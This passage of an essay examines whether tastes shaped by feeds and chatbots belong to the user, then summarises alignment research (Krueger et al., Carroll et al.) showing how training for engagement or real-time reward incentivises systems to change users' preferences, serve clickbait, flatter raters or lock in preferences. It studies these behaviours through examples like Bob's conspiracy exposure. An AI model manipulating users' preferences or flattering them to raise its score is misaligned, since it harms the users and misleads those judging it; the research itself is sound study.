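Under Khader's own definition, a preference is adaptive only if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in circumstances that were bad for her flourishing, and she would not have formed it in better ones. A preference for going without friends might meet all three conditions. Much of what software does to people's tastes doesn't threaten their basic flourishing and so falls outside this definition, but it could still matter to them whether a new taste is their own. Judging these cases requires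 a standard that doesn't depend on which taste is better.

### A reader who stops reading

Ines, another hypothetical user, reads long novels most evenings and would be sorry to stop. A year later, she watches 30-second clips instead, and novels bore her.

In one version of Ines's year, her friend Ravi causes the change. He loves short comic clips and brings a few along every Thursday. She finds the first dozen stupid, but he explains why a cut is funny, teases her about her nine-hundred-page books, and sends her more. By summer she is sending clips to him.

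In the other version, Ines installed an app to follow a book reviewer. It opens on a video that she didn't choose, and when that ends another begins. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) describes TikTok similarly, as a flow of short videos that users watch without directly choosing them. The feed on Ines's app learned in training to keep people watching. After ten at night she tends to leave the reviews halfway through and stay for the jokes, so it shows her more jokes.

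Both years leave her with exactly the same tastes, and she talks about them in the same way. She says that novels had become a duty and that she is happier now.

### Approving of the desire

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about their desires. An addict who hates his craving is driven by a desire he doesn't identify with, while one who is glad of it has made it his own. Gerald Dworkin built on this idea, defining autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and then accept them or try to change them. Ines has reflected and likes being someone who enjoys clips, so by this standard her taste is her own in both versions.

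An endorsement test depends only on a person's state of mind, so it must give the same result for two versions of a case that leave her in the same state. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that on such views a person remains autonomous as long as she endorses her motives, wherever they came from.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, rely on a similar standard when they say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This works well when a person's goals don't change. A smoker who wants to quit can say whether the nudge helped. Ines's goals changed, so her judgment depends on when she makes it. In January she would have called either year a loss, and twelve months later she calls either one a gain, so neither judgment distinguishes Ravi's influence from the feed's.

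An influence can also produce both a desire and the person's approval of it. In an example by Marilyn Friedman, a woman's upbringing has taught her that a good wife obeys. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. Frankfurt's approach favours her wish to be obedient because it is the higher-order desire. Most people would say that her reluctance to wash the dishes is the part of her that her upbringing didn't produce. Colburn adds that her wish to be obedient could be a case of sour grapes, if she formed it because her society left women no way to be independent.

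The same problem affects a recent proposal for designing AI. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want designers to govern how AI systems shape what people want. One of their constraints is an endorsement test. Let τ be everything that happens between a person and a system up to some time T, and let θ_T be her preferences at that time. A system may behave in a certain way only if

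D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where D is how dissatisfied she is with τ when she looks back on it with preferences θ_T, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. A feed can keep D low by giving Ines a good year. It can also keep D low by changing θ_T until she approves of whatever year she had. Kanwal and Tran want limits on manipulation as well, and those limits would have to rule out the second method, because this inequality doesn't.

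Adding a requirement of coherence doesn't solve the problem either. Luc Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that planning one's character leaves a person with preferences that fit together, while sour grapes does not. The fox stops liking these particular grapes without reconsidering what he likes in grapes generally. Kanwal and Tran likewise limit how much conflict a system may cause over time between a person's passing wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values. Ines has such a conflict in June, when she watches clips every night but still thinks of herself as a reader. The conflict would end if she either went back to books or stopped thinking of herself as a reader. An influence thorough enough to change her self-image could therefore meet the coherence requirement.

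One possible test is to ask what Ines would endorse under ideal conditions, with full information, no pressure and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues point out that the choice of conditions is itself a preference about preferences. Some people trust what they want when they are calm, while others feel that their real wants come out when they are angry or in love, and an influence could change which of these a person trusts.

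Endorsement is still useful evidence. In either version, if Ines disliked her new taste but kept watching, that would count against the taste being her own. Her approval is weaker evidence than her disapproval would be, because whatever changed her taste could easily have changed her opinion of it too.

### Approving of the history

Alfred Mele has a well-known example of two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things as well. Their dean wants more publications, so he has Beth brainwashed overnight without her knowledge, and she wakes up with Ann's values. She reflects on them and approves of them as warmly as Ann does. If only Ann's devotion to work is her own, the difference must lie in how each of them came to have it.

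John Christman's historical test, from 1991, looks at a person's attitude to the process that formed her desire. Roughly, the desire is hers if she didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her ability to reflect must also have been unimpaired at the time. This last condition is meant to address Friedman's obedient wife, whose upbringing may have left her unable to question it. It also prevents Beth's approval of her brainwashing from counting.

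This test can distinguish Ravi's influence from the feed's. Ines saw what Ravi was up to, grumbled about it and kept coming on Thursdays, so the taste she got from him is hers. She paid little attention to how the feed was changing. If somebody had told her in March that it was dropping the book reviews because she abandoned them when she was tired, she might well have stopped it, since she still loved novels then. If she were told the following January, she might shrug. Christman's test rightly depends on what she would have done in March, but nobody can now find that out.

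Whether the new taste is Ines's own also depends on Ines. Another user who spent the same year with the same feed might have been bored with novels for a decade and delighted to give them up. The new taste would then be his own. This is a reasonable account of whose desire it is, but it means that inspecting the feed alone cannot show whether its users' tastes are their own.

People can also reject the origin of a desire without disowning the desire. Suppose a man realizes that he took up opera at nineteen to impress a girl. The memory embarrasses him, and if he had understood his motive at the time, he might have been too proud to go. But he has now loved Verdi for thirty years, and it would be strange to tell him that this love is not his own.

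Colburn holds that a person decides for herself what is valuable only if her commitments are free of covert influence. This test does not depend on what she thinks of the process that shaped them. An influence is covert if it can explain her preference only while it stays hidden from her. He borrows a case from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. If they learn about the frames, the frames will no longer explain the preference. Some will find that they have their own reasons for wanting ice cream, and those reasons will explain it instead. Others will disown the preference and be left with an unwelcome craving.

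Colburn objects only to explanations that have to be hidden, which is narrower than objecting to hidden influence in general. The explanation for the fox's belief is one of them, because he can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because they are out of reach. By contrast, people don't decide to get hungry, and few could say why they like the street they live on, but if they learned the reason they would still be hungry and still like the street.

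Surprisingly, the condition can rule out the influence of Ines's friend Ravi but not that of the feed. Suppose the feed changed her mainly through habit, so that after watching thousands of clips she came to expect a joke every twenty seconds. She can learn this and go on liking clips for exactly the same reason, so the influence wasn't covert. Now suppose she was really drawn to Ravi's clips by a wish for his approval, and would have dropped them in embarrassment if she had noticed. Ravi's influence would then be covert. Colburn says that independence requires the absence of covert influence but leaves open whether that is enough, so he could still fault the feed on some other ground, which he would need to specify.

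### Noticing, questioning and resisting

The remaining approach is to look at what a person could do while she was changing. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that people's values can change and that only some of these changes are legitimate. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns how a government came to power and makes its decisions, not whether its policies are good.

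In Ammann's examples, several people come to love jazz. One man suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens closely until he appreciates it. A woman joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Another person has no views on jazz until a recommender system fills their screen with it. Ammann judges each change by how far the person directs it and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. She accepts the man's change but rejects the one the cult produces. She places the recommender case somewhere in between, because the user never went looking for jazz and may have found it hard to step back.

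The man had a reason to go to concerts before he could appreciate them. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they rest on a partial grasp of a value that the person hopes to understand properly later. The schoolboy who has yet to read Chekhov can also have a reason of this kind, because he can have an inkling that his teacher has found something worth having and act on it.

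Franklin and colleagues reach a similar position by considering people's preferences about how their preferences change, such as Marta's willingness to be persuaded but not worn down. They distinguish permissible change from manipulation partly by whether an influence engages people's capacity for reflective choice, an idea they take from Sunstein. They also object to "sludge", friction that benefits the designer and harms the user, such as hiding the setting that turns off autoplay behind several menus. A person who could in principle resist this friction may still give up before finding the setting.

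Ines could easily notice Ravi's influence because he was sitting next to her. She could question it by asking him what was so funny, and he could answer or admit that a clip was bad. She could resist it by bringing a book. With the feed, she could see the clips but not how the selection was changing, and the feed gave no reasons for its choices that she could question. She could resist by closing the app, which may have been easier than resisting Ravi, because she might have lost a friend if she had dropped his Thursdays. People who defend feeds because users can leave whenever they like have a point here, but that option is of little use to someone who hasn't noticed the feed's influence.

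A process test therefore favours Ravi over the feed, and Christman's probably does too, but only because of details that could have been different. Suppose Ravi had mocked her in front of their friends every time she mentioned a novel, until she stopped mentioning them and then stopped reading them. She would have noticed, but resisting would have been hard to bear. Or suppose the feed had shown her a monthly message explaining how its selection had changed and offering to bring the reviews back with one tap. If she had read these messages, thought about them and carried on, it would be hard to say that her new taste was any less her own than the one she got from a friendly Ravi.

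The historical and process tests can also give different results. Imagine that Ines had been trying for years to give up novels, which she read to please her late father, and would have welcomed anything that put her off them. Even the original feed then passes Christman's test, because she wouldn't have resisted it. It still fails a process test, because the process is as opaque as before. Her new desire seems to be her own, even though the company took no care over whether it would be. The historical test is better for deciding whether a desire belongs to a person, and the process test is better for judging how someone treated her.

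Neither kind of test requires that people be able to resist a change at every moment. People sign up for residential language courses because they know they would otherwise skip the lessons. Colburn mentions someone who fails to reform his character by open means and so hires an expert in covert ones. He doesn't know what techniques the expert is using, but he knows that he decided to have them used. These people directed the change at the point that mattered, when they chose to undergo it, though how much such consent excuses is a separate question.

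Ammann argues that AI systems can also do wrong by blocking legitimate changes in people's desires. If an app offered Ines only long novels for twenty years because she once chose them, it might keep her from finding out that she liked something else, even though it never gave her a new desire.

### Whether any desire is free of outside causes

Ines's love of novels also had outside causes. Perhaps her mother read to her every night, a librarian kept books back for her, and publishers spent heavily on covers that would attract her. If outside causes were enough to make a desire not her own, she would never have had a desire of her own to lose.

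Colburn calls this picture of autonomy a straw man, because independence has never meant that nothing influences a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, feminist philosophers typically reject accounts, such as Kant's, on which a decision is truly someone's own only if it comes from a "pure" self untouched by her actual circumstances. None of the tests above requires such a self, because they only distinguish between kinds of influence.

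A better version of the objection is that the distinction may be arbitrary. Bonicalzi and colleagues concede that theories which sort causal histories into good and bad have no easy, non-arbitrary way to separate causes that defeat autonomy from ordinary ones. They also cite a large but contested body of psychology research in which trivial features of a situation influence people's choices. Perhaps people accept influence from friends but find it sinister from feeds only because they have had friends for longer.

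The variations on Ines's story partly answer this. A cruel Ravi does worse on the tests than an open feed, so the tests aren't simply biased in favour of human beings. Her childhood is a harder case, because at four she couldn't question or resist her mother's taste in bedtime stories. If that disqualifies a desire, then her love of novels was never hers either.

The natural reply is that she could revise her taste for novels later. At fifteen she was free to find Dickens tedious and say so, and since she kept reading, the taste became hers however it began. That seems right, but then the same must hold for her taste for the clips. However the feed gave it to her, it can become her own if she can now question it and go back to novels if she wants to.

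Whether she is able to is partly a matter of fact. She could delete the app for a month and read for half an hour each evening, even in the first week or two, when it would probably bore her. If she then still preferred clips, nobody would have much reason to call the preference the feed's. If she found she had missed novels, or could no longer follow one, her contentment in January would look more like the fox's. The feed won't suggest this experiment unless somebody designs it to, because every evening she spends with a book lowers the score its training rewards.

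## Why training for satisfaction rewards changing people

A feed's score depends on both what it shows a user and what the user is like, so training can raise the score by changing either one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell drew attention to this in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A content algorithm rewarded for clicks can learn what a user likes, but it can also raise its score by changing the user so that her clicks are easier to predict.

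This matters more because some tastes produce more engagement than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a platform may have more content for one taste than for another, and that people with a strong preference may engage more than people with only mild ones. If people who love clips rarely stop at one, a feed with plenty of clips gets more engagement when more of its users love them.

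Between 2020 and 2024, researchers built mathematical models of Russell's point, mostly with feeds in mind. The models also apply to chatbots like Marta's and any other system that learns from how people respond to it.

### Two ways to predict a click

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news feed that scores well when it correctly predicts what users will click. Its score can rise because it gets better at predicting its current users or because it ends up with users who are easier to predict. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change that a system causes in its own future data. A feed can cause such a shift by making users more interested in clips, but also by boring people who like novels until they leave. When they leave, its accuracy goes up although nobody's taste has changed. A company's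 satisfaction scores can also rise because the people who would have given low scores have left.

Such shifts aren't always bad. A collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes, and that is why people buy one.

Krueger and his co-authors distinguish three things that people often confuse. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it wouldn't. It is pursued if the system actually behaves that way. Engineers can hide an incentive to change users by training the system with rewards only for the next click, not for anything that click leads to.

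They then showed how easily a hidden incentive can start to affect a system's behavior. In one experiment, a simple program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, playing each round against its own previous choice. Defecting always adds half a point to its score in the current round and takes a full point off in the next. If training rewards only the current round, the program should learn to defect, and with ordinary training it did.

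The next experiment added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Many programs now learned to cooperate, even though the scoring had not changed. Those that had cooperated a round earlier were doing better when the programs were compared, so they were more likely to be copied. A company might do something similar without noticing, by training several feeds to maximise short-term results and then keeping whichever has the best monthly figures.

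One learning method failed the test even without this selection, and kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The program tended to repeat its last choice, so it usually cooperated right after cooperating, when rewards were higher whatever it chose. This made cooperation seem more rewarding than it was.

Krueger and his co-authors also built a toy news feed. Whenever it puts a topic at the top for one type of user, users of that type become more interested in the topic, and they become more or less loyal to the feed depending on how much they like what they see. With population-based training, the feed took less time to learn to predict clicks, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Typically only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only in feeds that predicted more than 60% of clicks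 correctly, so weak systems apparently couldn't exploit the incentive. The experiment shows that a change in the training method can amplify drift, but it isn't evidence that real readers drift, because the researchers wrote the drift into the environment.

They also tried to remedy this by repeatedly moving each program between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of its actions would go to another program. This worked well in the cooperation game but not in the news feed.

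### A model in which the scoring changes

Engineers usually describe a task for reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the situations that can arise, the actions a system can take, the chances that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

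M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in, such as whether the choir rehearses tonight.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. Each one, written θ, covers everything that affects how she scores things, including her preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability that the world and the person end up in particular states at the next step, given their present states and the AI's action.
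- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step.

Marta can therefore score the same evening differently depending on θ, and what the chatbot does this evening affects how she will score the next one. Because θ includes beliefs as well as preferences, the model's definition of a change in scoring is much wider than a preference shift. It also covers Marta learning that the church is freezing.

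To train a system, somebody has to decide which version's scores to add up. Training on clicks or messages settles this without anybody thinking about it, because Thursday's clicks come from Ines as she is on Thursday. The system then maximises what Carroll and his co-authors call real-time reward:

U_RT(ξ) = Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

Here ξ is the whole course of events and H is the horizon, the number of steps that count. Feeds trained by reinforcement learning come closest to using real-time reward, one of eight possible objectives the paper compares.

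Carroll and colleagues prove that once somebody has chosen an objective, any DR-MDP can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP by treating the person's cognitive state as part of the state of the world. But the rewriting doesn't help anyone choose the objective, and the usual notation makes it easy to adopt real-time reward without noticing that there were alternatives.

Later work describes people in more detail. Kanwal and Tran treat a person's passing wants and deeper values as changing at different speeds, so a feed might change what Ines wants at eleven at night long before it changes whether she thinks of herself as a reader. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) looks at a whole population rather than one user, and examines how strongly AI systems should follow people's inferred preferences when society is changing too.

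### What it pays to do to Bob

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man named Bob. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist if the AI shows him the content, and otherwise keeps or returns to his original views.

Bob as he originally is gives −100 to being shown this content and 10 to being left alone. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he gives 100 to being shown it and −100 to being left alone. Each step counts according to who Bob is when it begins, so the first exposure costs 100 and every later one earns 100. If the AI shows him the content at every one of H steps, the total is

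−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

If it always leaves him alone, the total is 10H.

| Steps | Always showing the content | Always leaving him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob yields more reward when 100H − 200 is greater than 10H, which is true for three or more steps (H greater than about 2.2). No other plan then does better than influencing him immediately, because starting later wastes steps that could have yielded 100 and stopping early loses 100. A system that maximises real-time reward over ten steps will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist at the first opportunity, although he hates the idea.

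The total of 800 combines scores from the original Bob and the altered Bob. The original Bob would give all ten exposures a total of −1,000, and the altered Bob would give them 1,000. Being left alone for ten steps is worth 100 to the original Bob and −1,000 to the altered one. No plan is best by both sets of scores, and Carroll and his co-authors call such cases normatively ambiguous.

Raising a fixed penalty only delays the point at which influence becomes worthwhile. If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, −100 might be far too small, because he would be giving up the rest of his life as he knows it. With −1,000 instead, the total for constant exposure is 100H − 1,100, and influence becomes worthwhile from the thirteenth step instead of the third. If he knew the system's horizon, he could choose a number large enough to outweigh all the later rewards. But then the altered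 Bob should be allowed to raise his numbers too, and the result would depend on which of them exaggerates more.

Real-time reward can even favour a change that every version of a person opposes. In another of their examples, a person gives a score of 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After she has been influenced, she gives them 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone in both states, but she scores both options higher after the influence. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

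If a chatbot taught Marta to give nines to conversations that she used to give sevens, its score would go up even if she thought no better of the conversations. We could reasonably defend the chatbot for making her happier if a nine meant the same before and after. Adding up the scores assumes that it does, and philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to compare how well off a person is at different times by adding numbers like these.

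We also can't tell from the arithmetic whether a change is bad. Suppose Diana is lying tired on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She rates being nudged at −100 now, but at 100 once she has some energy. The mathematical structure and the totals are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people who would object to what the AI does to Bob would forgive the trainer, or thank it.

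### When changing someone is bound to pay

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result, Theorem 1, for DR-MDPs in which everything is finite, each action has one certain outcome, and the person has only two ways of scoring, an original θ₀ and an altered θ₁. She starts with θ₀, changes to θ₁ only if the AI takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and never changes back.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an unlimited number of steps, when the AI starts in state s with a person in state θ and follows the policy π:

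r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) U_RT(first h steps)

Let s₀ be the starting state, s₁ the state just after the influence, and Π₀ the set of policies that never change the person. The theorem states that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max_{π₀ ∈ Π₀} r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for some ε greater than zero, then for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person.

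If the AI can get more reward per step in the long run from the altered person than it ever could from the original one, then given enough steps, altering her always yields more total reward. The proof rests on the same fact as Bob's arithmetic. The AI loses reward only once by changing her, however large that loss is, and gains extra reward at every step afterward. Over h steps, the gain adds up to more than εh, which eventually exceeds any fixed loss.

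The theorem doesn't quite apply to Bob, because he recovers when the AI leaves him alone. It would apply if the change were permanent. The altered Bob can yield a reward of 100 per step and the original Bob at most 10, a gap of 90.

The theorem assumes that the altered person scores higher. It doesn't show that such an alteration exists for Ines or Marta, or that any system could bring it about. "Long enough" may also mean longer than any horizon that a company uses. Real people change gradually, change back, and don't respond consistently to the same remark, so the result describes a mathematical tendency more than it predicts what any given feed will do. But it does show that a person's initial dislike of a change, however strong, is not enough to protect her from it.

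### How far ahead the system looks

If training over long horizons rewards influence, an obvious remedy is to shorten the horizons. With a horizon of two steps, the AI doesn't influence Bob. Training that rewards a chatbot only for Marta's next reply gives it no incentive to spend a month talking her out of the choir, and can't teach it a strategy that takes that long.

Engineers often limit a system's foresight gradually. They multiply a reward one step ahead by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. If the AI dealt with Bob indefinitely, constant exposure would pay when

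−100 + 100γ/(1 − γ) > 10/(1 − γ),

that is, when γ is above 0.55. A short-sighted system has γ = 0, so it would leave him alone.

But some kinds of influence bring an immediate reward. Suppose a feed scores 2 points for showing an honest article and 3 for a clickbait headline, but clickbait disappoints readers and lowers their trust, so everything shown afterwards scores only 1. (The numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues use a case of this kind.) A feed optimized for only the next step shows the clickbait. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait scores 3 + 9 = 12, while showing only honest articles scores 20, so a feed optimized over ten steps starts with an honest article. The best ten-step plan saves one piece of clickbait for the last step, when lost trust no longer affects the score, but a feed that makes a new ten-step plan at every step never reaches that last step. YouTube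 explored optimizing over longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked.

A longer horizon can make a system less deceptive, because its score then includes harms that show up later. It also lets the system discover strategies that a shorter horizon would rule out. A video feed that plans over months may stop tricking people into clicking and start building habits that they find hard to break. The harm from these habits affects its score only if people who regret the time they spend on the app use it less, and people with a habit often don't.

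As the horizon grows, the incentive to influence someone can also appear and then disappear. In one example from the 2024 paper, leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing her loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, one point less each time. With a horizon of one step, the system can't change her. With two to five steps it can, but it scores higher by leaving her alone. From six to fifteen steps, influencing her scores higher because the later rewards make up for the initial loss. From sixteen steps on, leaving her alone scores higher again because the rewards for influencing her have fallen too far. An engineer who shortened the horizon from twenty steps to ten, hoping to make the system safer, would therefore give it an incentive to influence her.

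A product can usually influence its users in many ways, and each is rewarded over its own range of planning horizons. No single horizon is sure to exclude them all. Shortening the horizon also makes a system worse at legitimate tasks that take time. A tutor that looks only one answer ahead can't plan a course, and an assistant with the same limitation wouldn't be rewarded for helping Marta through three awkward rehearsals so that the fourth goes better.

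### A simulated feed

Carroll and colleagues (2022) describe a way to measure these effects before releasing a feed, and test it on simulated users. They had to simulate users because nobody can check a measure of preference change against real people's true preferences.

The simulation represents each user's taste and each item as a direction. An item produces more engagement the closer its direction is to the user's taste. Engagement is uᵀx, where u is the taste and x is the item. At each step the feed offers a selection, and the user picks from it with some randomness, favouring items that suit her. Her taste then changes, following a model by the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues. It drifts towards tastes that would suit what she has come to expect from the feed, but not so far that she loses too much, judged by her present taste.

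All users started with tastes near 130 degrees. The researchers made users with tastes around 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a feed could earn more from anyone whose tastes shifted there.

The study compared a short-sighted feed, which maximises engagement with the next item, with a feed trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. The long-horizon feed moved users far from their original tastes and gathered them in one small region. The short-sighted feed did the same to a lesser degree. Under a baseline feed that chose items at random, users' tastes also drifted, but they stayed more spread out and tended towards the other side. The researchers call this baseline drift the "natural" preference shift.

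Their remedy starts from a list of "safe shifts", meaning changes that they have some reason to trust. They chose two, keeping one's initial taste and changing as one would with a random feed. They then trained feeds to maximise

E[r(u_t) + ν₁ r(u_0) + ν₂ r(u_t^random)],

where r(u) is the engagement that the chosen items would produce in someone with taste u. The first term uses the user's current taste, the next uses the taste she began with, and the last uses the taste she would have had with a random feed. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ say how much the added terms count, and in the experiment all three terms counted equally. A feed can still change people under this rule, but it loses points if it gives them things that their unchanged selves would have had no use for.

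The table shows the average total for each feed over 1,000 simulated users, when the researchers had full access to the users' true tastes.

| Taste used to score the items | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| With a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
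| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

A manager who saw only the top row would choose the long-horizon feed without the penalty, even though the content its users consumed had slightly negative value by their original tastes.

The penalised long-horizon feed scores best on the sum, as expected, because training rewarded it for that sum. The more informative result is that it still produced a fair amount of engagement. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight. It was about 8% compared with the short-sighted feed, but about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon feed, which few companies would call slight.

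Real companies can't see their users' tastes, so the researchers also trained a neural network on 7,500 ten-step histories to infer tastes from past choices and predict how they would change under a new feed. When they used this network both to train the feeds and to judge them, the penalised long-horizon feed still came out better than the unpenalised one. But the network overrated the unpenalised feed, estimating a sum of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised feed, 15.15, was close to the true 15.52. A company relying on such a network would have picked the right feed but badly underestimated how far the other one had moved people from tastes the researchers trusted.

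Simulations can't show how often any of this happens to real users. The researchers say they chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and that it might not in other settings. They also had to assume a rule for how people choose, and their simulated users' tastes change only in response to what the feed offers. Ines's tastes might also change because of Ravi, a new job or a bad winter. In the simulation, a preference is whatever explains the next choice, so it can't represent someone who watches clips every night and wishes she didn't.

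The penalty also has drawbacks. If a feed introduced Ines to poetry and she came to love it, the penalty would count against the feed unless she would also have come to love poetry with a random one. The researchers accept this because they would rather flag some harmless changes than miss harmful ones. Their "natural" baseline, the random feed, is also a compromise. Ideally, they would compare a user with someone who had access to all the content there is and full control over how her tastes developed. A random feed isn't designed to get anything out of her, but people's tastes don't naturally develop through watching randomly chosen videos.

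### From an incentive to evidence

A feed with an incentive to change people may never do so, because the effect of one video on a person's tastes is small and slow and may be lost among everything else that affects her clicks. Improving the feed's predictions may be an easier way to raise the score. A feed can also change people's tastes without any incentive to do so, as a random feed does in the simulation.

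Researchers also use the word "incentive" in different ways. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's scoring develops, compared with an AI that does nothing. Their definition includes side effects, so it can apply even when the change adds nothing to the score. Other researchers use the word only when a system could score higher by controlling the change. Calling a feed's influence on Ines incentivised may therefore mean that changing her taste raises the feed's score, or only that the highest-scoring feed changes her taste as a side effect.

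Suppose the company's records show that Ines watched more clips every month. The feed may have changed her in order to raise its score, or it may have gradually found what she had liked all along. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that repeated selection may reflect an existing preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both. Her requests to a chatbot are ambiguous in the same way, since each may depend on its earlier replies.

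In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. In their 2024 paper, they still considered it an open question whether recommender systems in use discover harmful long-term strategies, though they thought clickbait and flattering chatbots were to be expected given the incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that training assistants on human feedback "may reward models for manipulating users". Field studies are also relevant, but most measure how a feed affects people without examining why training led the system to behave that way.

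A company could test both. It could train one feed on the next click and another on a month of clicks, choose versions that predict equally well, and randomly assign users to one of them or to a feed in date order. If the tastes of people using the feed trained on a month of clicks changed more than other users' tastes, and moved towards those that produced the most clicks, that would be good evidence that the feed had learned to get more clicks by changing people. The company would also have to track everyone who left during the test, because departures could change the average tastes of the remaining users even if no individual's tastes had changed.

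## Which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve

Even a company that knew exactly how its product changed people would have to decide which of those people's preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues (2024) introduce this problem with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

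Refusing to place the order would overrule an adult's decision about her own dinner, but placing it would make her original instruction useless, since she gave it for evenings like this one.

In a second version, the company has trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. The assistant learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, feels no guilt and sincerely approves of the assistant, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

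### When no plan suits every version of a person

Let R_θ(t) be the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step t. A policy is optimal for θ if it gives the highest expected value of

Σ R_θ(t), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

This sum covers all H steps, including those when she is in some other state. A situation is normatively ambiguous, as Bob's was, if no single policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach.

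The assistant can't avoid the problem by obeying whichever Alice is present, because each version of Alice scores every step. The health-conscious Alice gave her instruction because she has views about what should happen on the evenings when she no longer cares about her health.

Many changes in preference cause no such conflict. If Alice wants her prescriptions renewed both before and after she loses interest in vegetables, the assistant should renew them. When a person's earlier and later preferences do conflict, a designer has to choose what the AI should maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

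### The present, final or initial self

Real-time reward, Σ R_{θ_t}(t), scores each step by the person's state at that step. This is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. But it can reward an AI for changing people so that they give higher scores, as it did with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

Final reward, Σ R_{θ_H}(t), scores everything by the preferences the person ends up with. This is attractive because people often judge better in hindsight, but the AI can influence those final preferences. In Bob's case, it can do so in a single step. If the AI shows him the conspiracy content, he comes to rate seeing it 100, whereas if the AI leaves him alone, he rates being left alone only 10.

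Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. A rater judges a reply after reading it, so a reply can score well by flattering her, sounding authoritative or leaving out something she would want to know.

Initial reward, Σ R_{θ_0}(t), scores everything by the preferences the person starts with. An AI maximising it may have a reason to stop her preferences from changing, even though it would seem to have no reason to change them itself, since her later opinions can't affect the score. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, a term they adapt from discussions of advanced AI fixing the values of whole societies. For example, a therapy chatbot that learns what to maximise from a client who approves of his unhealthy habits of thought may keep encouraging those habits when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

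Lock-in can involve active interference. In the cooking game Overcooked, players carry onions to a pot and finished soups to a counter. Suppose a player at first enjoys only delivering soups, but comes to enjoy whatever task she does. A robot partner that serves her initial taste has an incentive to stop her from putting even one onion in the pot, because she might start to like doing so. It would do this even when the onion would help them win.

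Retraining the AI on a user's latest preferences may not help, because if the AI has kept her from changing, she will ask for the same thing again.

### The unhappy poet

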